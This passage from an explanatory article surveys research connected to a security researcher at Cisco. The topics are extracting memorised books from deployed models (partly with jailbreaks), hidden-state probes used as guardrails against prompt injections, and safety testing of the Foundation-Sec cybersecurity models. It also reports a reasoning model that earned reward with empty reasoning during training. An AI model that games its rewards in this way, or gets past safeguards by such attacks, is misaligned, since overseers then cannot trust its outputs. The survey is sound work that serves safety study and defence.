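Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) later needed much less text to start from. In *Extracting books from production language models*, they tested four deployed models in August and September 2025, giving each a short passage from the start of a book and asking it to continue. They counted only long passages that matched the original almost word for word. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They needed a jailbreak only for Claude and GPT-4.1.

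These are the most striking cases, and most of the experiments by Ahmed and colleagues recovered 10% or less. They mostly chose books that an open-weight model was already known to have memorised. They used different settings for each model, so the four figures can't be used to rank the models. Still, recovering nearly a whole novel from its opening lines is a far more serious failure than anything in the 2024 study.

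In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose, then gave them summaries of books that were not in the tuning data. The models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books by the paper's main measure, and some single passages ran to more than 460 words. Liu and colleagues also compared stages of training in Llama-3.1-405B. The base model reproduced 92% of one book. The version trained to follow instructions scored between 10.5% and 24.5% on the books tested, and further tuning raised the scores to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Alignment hid the memorised text and further tuning exposed it again, which is close to what Nelson had proposed for harmful answers.

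Cooper, who co-wrote the study by Ahmed and colleagues, accepts the long passages as genuine but rejects the main measure. That measure counts any run of five matching words and pools the matches from 100 attempts per excerpt, and the summaries in the prompts may have supplied some of the wording. Cooper also criticises the paper for not testing books published after the models' training cutoffs, the kind of control that Su and colleagues had used in their first round.

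A breakdown in the current version of the paper supports part of this criticism. When the tuning data came from a different author, 76.6% of the words counted as reproduced were in matches of only five to nine words, and 5.6% were in matches of 50 or more. But for *Coraline*, passages of at least 50 words covered 68.9% of the book, too much to be plausibly explained by chance or a plot summary. The evidence that tuning can bring back memorised text is therefore strong for some books, but the higher overall percentages probably overstate how much the models had stored.

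## Cisco's purchase and Nelson's research there, 2024 to 2026

Cisco, the US networking equipment maker, announced in *Fortifying the future of Security for AI* on 26 August 2024 that it intended to buy Robust Intelligence. On 24 September, it added a note to the announcement saying it had completed the purchase. A later Cisco page gives the completion date as October 2024, but the September note is better evidence because Cisco wrote it at the time. The October date may come from a 14 October update to the announcement, which only links to an analyst firm's report. Cisco did not disclose the price, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco snaps up AI model and data security startup Robust Intelligence* (2024). Cisco's investment arm had already put money into the start-up.

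### Where the products and staff went

Robust Intelligence had sold its firewall for developers to add to their applications. Cisco planned to build the same kind of check into its networking and security products, which a customer's traffic already passes through. In principle, that would also cover applications whose developers had not added a filter.

Cisco AI Defense followed the purchase. Cisco calls Robust Intelligence "foundational" to the product, which fits the plan but doesn't show how much of the start-up's original testing and filtering software is still in use.

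Some of the staff went to Foundation AI, a research group within Cisco. Its first model report, from April 2025, lists Nelson alongside Singer and Oshiba, the start-up's founders. Zhao, one of the group's researchers, helps turn its results into Cisco products. The group's other releases include Antares, a family of small open-weight models, and VLoc Bench, which tests whether AI agents can find vulnerable code in a large body of software.

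Nelson's stated role at Cisco is engineering architect. His most recent confirmed affiliation is Foundation AI, from a January 2026 report that lists him ninth of 21 authors.

### Detecting harmful requests from inside a model

An LLM processes text in a series of layers. For every token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and passes it to the next layer. The model uses the final layer's hidden state to choose the next token. A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states. To build one, researchers run labelled texts through the model, record the hidden states and fit the probe to predict the labels.

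The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number *h* in the hidden state by a weight *w*, adds the results and a constant *b*, and puts the text in one group if the total is above zero:

w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b > 0.

Two groups of texts are linearly separable if some set of weights puts one group above zero and the other below.

Nelson is third of six authors on a study of this property, first circulated in July 2025 as *Large Language Models Encode Semantics in Low-Dimensional Linear Subspaces* and published that December as *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*. In the published version, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) examined the hidden states of 11 models on texts from six scientific topics. They found that the topics were linearly separable and differed along relatively few directions, although a hidden state usually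 contains thousands of numbers. The separation was clearer in deeper layers. It also grew when a prompt called for structured reasoning or for behaviour associated with alignment, even if the surface content stayed the same.

Saglam and colleagues then trained a probe on final-layer hidden states to serve as a guardrail. They describe it as a proof of concept and report that it "substantially improves refusal rates" on malicious queries and prompt injections that had got past both the model's safety alignment and external filters. Because the probe was a small neural network, which can draw curved as well as straight boundaries between groups, its success does not directly test whether harmful and harmless requests are linearly separable.

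A higher refusal rate is only useful if the probe still lets ordinary requests through. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot receives 10,000 requests a day, 10 of them malicious. A probe that catches 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest would stop 9 attacks and block about 200 legitimate requests.

A probe needs access to the model's internals, so a customer who rents a closed model could not add one, whereas the AI Firewall needed only the text going in and out. Fine-tuning can also change the model's hidden states, so a probe might need retraining after each round. Nelson's 2024 article had recommended a safety layer that tuning could not affect, which a probe does not fully provide.

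A later paper, *LLM Safety From Within* (2026), argues that guard models that read only the final layer miss useful safety signals spread through the earlier layers. Its detector, SIREN, finds individual neurons that respond to harmful content and combines them across layers. SIREN outperformed leading open-source guard models while using 250 times fewer trainable parameters. This is a good reason to try reading more layers, though it doesn't show how much Saglam and colleagues' probe would gain.

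It is harder to know what a probe has learned. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, a forum post, followed probes through the training of an open model. It measured how often a probe ranks a harmful prompt above a harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes scored about 0.9 or higher even on versions of the model that had barely begun training and could hardly have learned what harm is. This is probably because the harmful prompts contained telltale words, which a probe can pick up even from an untrained network. In a follow-up test, described in another version of the post, an LLM rewrote the prompts in different words with the same meaning. A similar check would be valuable for any guardrail of this kind.

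Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested whether probes can tell harmful requests from harmless ones that look similar. The probes detected risky subject matter well but were poor at distinguishing context. When Schwarz set classifiers trained on such pairs to catch 95% of the harmful requests in their own data, they wrongly blocked 79.6% to 100% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which are designed to look dangerous. Schwarz's probes were different from Saglam and colleagues', but the result makes the missing false-alarm rate more worrying, particularly for security staff, who ask about malware and break-ins as part of their job.

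A probe could also learn to predict refusal instead of harm. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* reports that models represent the two along different directions. If a probe mostly tracked the refusal signal, a jailbreak that suppressed refusal might get past the probe too. Training the probe on both successful jailbreaks and requests the model refuses would reduce that risk.

### The Foundation-Sec models

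Most of the work Nelson has co-written at Cisco uses AI for cybersecurity rather than protecting AI systems against attack. Foundation-Sec-8B is a family of open-weight models built from Meta's Llama 3.1-8B for tasks such as summarising alerts, ranking vulnerabilities and drafting incident reports. The team built them partly because commercial models often refuse legitimate security questions.

*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025) describes the base model, released in April 2025, and lists Nelson fourth of 18 authors. The team collected over 4 tebibytes of raw web data and kept just under 25 gibibytes of cleaned text, about 0.6%. A keyword filter picked out possible security documents, and a small classifier removed many of the false matches. After removing duplicates and personal information, the team had 5.1 billion tokens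 and used 99% of them to continue Llama's basic training. The January 2026 report gives 8 billion tokens for the same model, so the size of the training set is uncertain.

A base model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues presented the chat version in August 2025 in the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*. Nelson was third of 17 authors. The team trained the base model on example instructions and answers, then on preferences between answers. They chose to rely on the earlier training for security knowledge, partly because other researchers had found that teaching a model new facts during fine-tuning makes it more likely to invent things.

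Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the reasoning version in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*. They went back to the base model and trained it to write out its reasoning before each answer, using about two million synthetic examples generated with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Roughly a quarter of the examples concerned cybersecurity. The researchers then had the model write five answers to each of a further set of problems, and used software to reward the correct ones.

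In this last stage, the reward depended only on the final answer, so the model began to give correct answers with empty or meaningless reasoning, sometimes just the word "No". Yang and colleagues added a penalty for reasoning that was missing, very short or repetitive. This restored the written explanations but did not check whether they were sound. The report's claim that the reasoning can be audited therefore warrants caution, since a plausible explanation may not be what produced the answer.

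The three reports share several tests. In root-cause matching, the model reads a description of a software vulnerability and names the underlying type of weakness. The threat-intelligence test has 2,500 multiple-choice questions, and SecBench covers security knowledge more broadly.

| Version and test | Foundation-Sec | Llama 3.1-8B | Llama 70B | OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, root-cause matching | 72.0% | 63.0% | 70.9% | 65.9% (GPT-4o-mini) |
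| Base, threat intelligence | 66.2% | 62.3% | 67.8% | 67.0% (GPT-4o-mini) |
| Base, SecBench | 72.3% | 73.5% | 83.2% | 80.0% (GPT-4o-mini) |
| Chat, root-cause matching | 69.2% | 55.8% | 62.3% | 65.5% (GPT-4o-mini) |
| Chat, threat intelligence | 64.4% | 61.7% | 69.5% | 67.2% (GPT-4o-mini) |
| Chat, SecBench | 68.5% | 72.3% | 83.9% | 80.3% (GPT-4o-mini) |
| Reasoning, root-cause matching | 75.3% | 53.1% | 68.4% | 72.8% (GPT-5) |
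| Reasoning, threat intelligence | 69.1% | 60.7% | 69.2% | 81.9% (GPT-5) |
| Reasoning, SecBench | 72.5% | 74.9% | 84.2% | 88.8% (GPT-5) |

The chat and reasoning rows use the chat versions of Llama, and the last three use Llama 3.3 for the 70B model. Test settings also changed between reports, so comparisons across a row are more reliable than comparisons down a column.

All three versions are very good at root-cause matching for their size. They beat the small Llama by 3 to 8 points on the threat-intelligence questions but do slightly worse on SecBench. Weerawardhena and colleagues write that their chat model outperforms Llama "on a range of cybersecurity tasks", but it scored higher on only two of the six security tests in their main comparison. The base model also lost some general knowledge through the extra training. It scored 59.3% on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, compared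 with 61.7% for the original Llama.

The model could have memorised the root-cause answers, because the vulnerability descriptions come from public records and the training data included security websites that publish them. Yang and colleagues tested for this using 3,000 recent entries, mostly from 2025. The reasoning model scored 70.4%, against 47.3% for Llama 3.1-8B and 70.1% for GPT-5. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain most of its lead over Llama, and the gap with GPT-5 is too small to matter.

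The model's reasoning gains were less consistent. On the team's 200-question test of multi-step security reasoning, it scored 44.0% before the reward-based training and 41.1% after it. GPT-5 scored 64.3%. The training raised the model's scores on many general tests. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, its score rose from 9.6% to 54.8%. Yang and colleagues attribute much of that gain to better instruction-following, since the earlier version seems to have failed largely by not doing what the question asked.

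### Safety of the Foundation-Sec models

In Nelson's 2024 experiment, fine-tuned models had given far more harmful answers than the original. His new team was now releasing its own fine-tuned models, but it built them from Llama's base version, which has no safety alignment to lose. Their safety therefore depends on how much protection the later training added.

Both reports on the finished models state that they received no dedicated safety alignment beyond basic instruction-tuning. The reasoning model's training set was nevertheless 8.9% safety data, or about 178,000 examples if the share counts examples. The team tested the models on 400 harmful requests from HarmBench and counted an answer as a pass if the model refused or replied safely. Yang and colleagues give these results:

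| Model and protection | Passed | Failures out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, chat version | 62.75% | 149 |
| Foundation-Sec chat model, with standing instructions | 95.00% | 20 |
| Reasoning model, no standing instructions | 54.25% | 183 |
| Reasoning model, with standing instructions | 93.00% | 28 |
| Reasoning model, with standing instructions and Llama Guard | 98.25% | 7 |

The August 2025 report had listed the chat model at 92% alone and 99% with Llama Guard. Neither report explains the difference between 92% and 95%, which is 12 requests.

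Most of the reasoning model's safety comes from its standing instructions, the text a developer places before every conversation. Without them, it failed on 183 requests, 34 more than the ordinary Llama chat model, which apparently had none either. The large lead of Cisco's chat model over Llama may also depend heavily on its instructions. Anyone who downloads the models can change or delete these instructions, so they will help a company whose staff use the model as supplied but won't stop someone who wants a less restricted one.

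Llama Guard cut the remaining failures from 28 to 7. Nelson's 2024 article had included no such measurement. The team advises customers to add such a filter. But Yang and colleagues overstate the result when they call it "near-complete protection against adversarial prompts". The August report describes the 400 prompts as a test of "simple toxicity" and warns that the model had no specific training against jailbreaks. A high score on plain requests can't replace a test against a search method like TAP. An earlier version of Llama Guard did little to stop TAP on GPT-4 Turbo.

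HarmBench also has no harmless requests, so these results leave open how often the filter would block an analyst's legitimate question about ransomware.

An independent study from the University of Kent found that fine-tuning on cybersecurity data harmed model safety much more. In *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data*, ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) fine-tuned seven open-weight models on 54,928 instruction-response pairs. They ran 275 automated attacks, combining 11 attack techniques with 25 vulnerabilities, and averaged the results of five runs. On a scale where 1 is fully secure, Llama 3.1 8B's score against prompt injection fell from 0.95 to 0.15. Every model became less safe in all ten categories scored.

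The training data probably explains much of the contrast with Cisco's results. The Kent researchers deliberately trained on descriptions of malicious acts, including how to create malware and deceive people, but not on working harmful code. Cisco's team trained its models to follow general instructions and, at least for the reasoning model, included safety examples. The tests also differed, as the Kent attacks used disguised and multi-turn requests while Cisco reported results for plain ones. The Foundation-Sec models might do considerably worse on the Kent test than on HarmBench.

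The Kent starting point is also in some doubt. The paper's reference for Llama 3.1 8B leads to Meta's base version, but a score of 0.95 would be expected from a well-protected chat model. Either the researchers used the chat version and cited the wrong page, or the base model scored well for another reason, such as failing to follow the instructions in the attacks. In the second case, part of the drop would reflect the model learning to follow instructions.

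ElZemity and colleagues also tested a remedy. They had another LLM reword the training data to add warnings, legal limits and defensive context while keeping the technical content. Llama 3 8B failed 8.6% of prompt-injection tests before tuning, 63.2% after tuning on the original data and 4.5% after tuning on the reworded data. The reworded data left the model slightly safer than before any tuning in six of the seven categories in this test, but misinformation failures rose from 14.9% to 19.7%. They tried the remedy on only one model, but the result suggests that a company can teach a model about attacks without giving up most of its safety, provided it writes the training examples with safety in mind.
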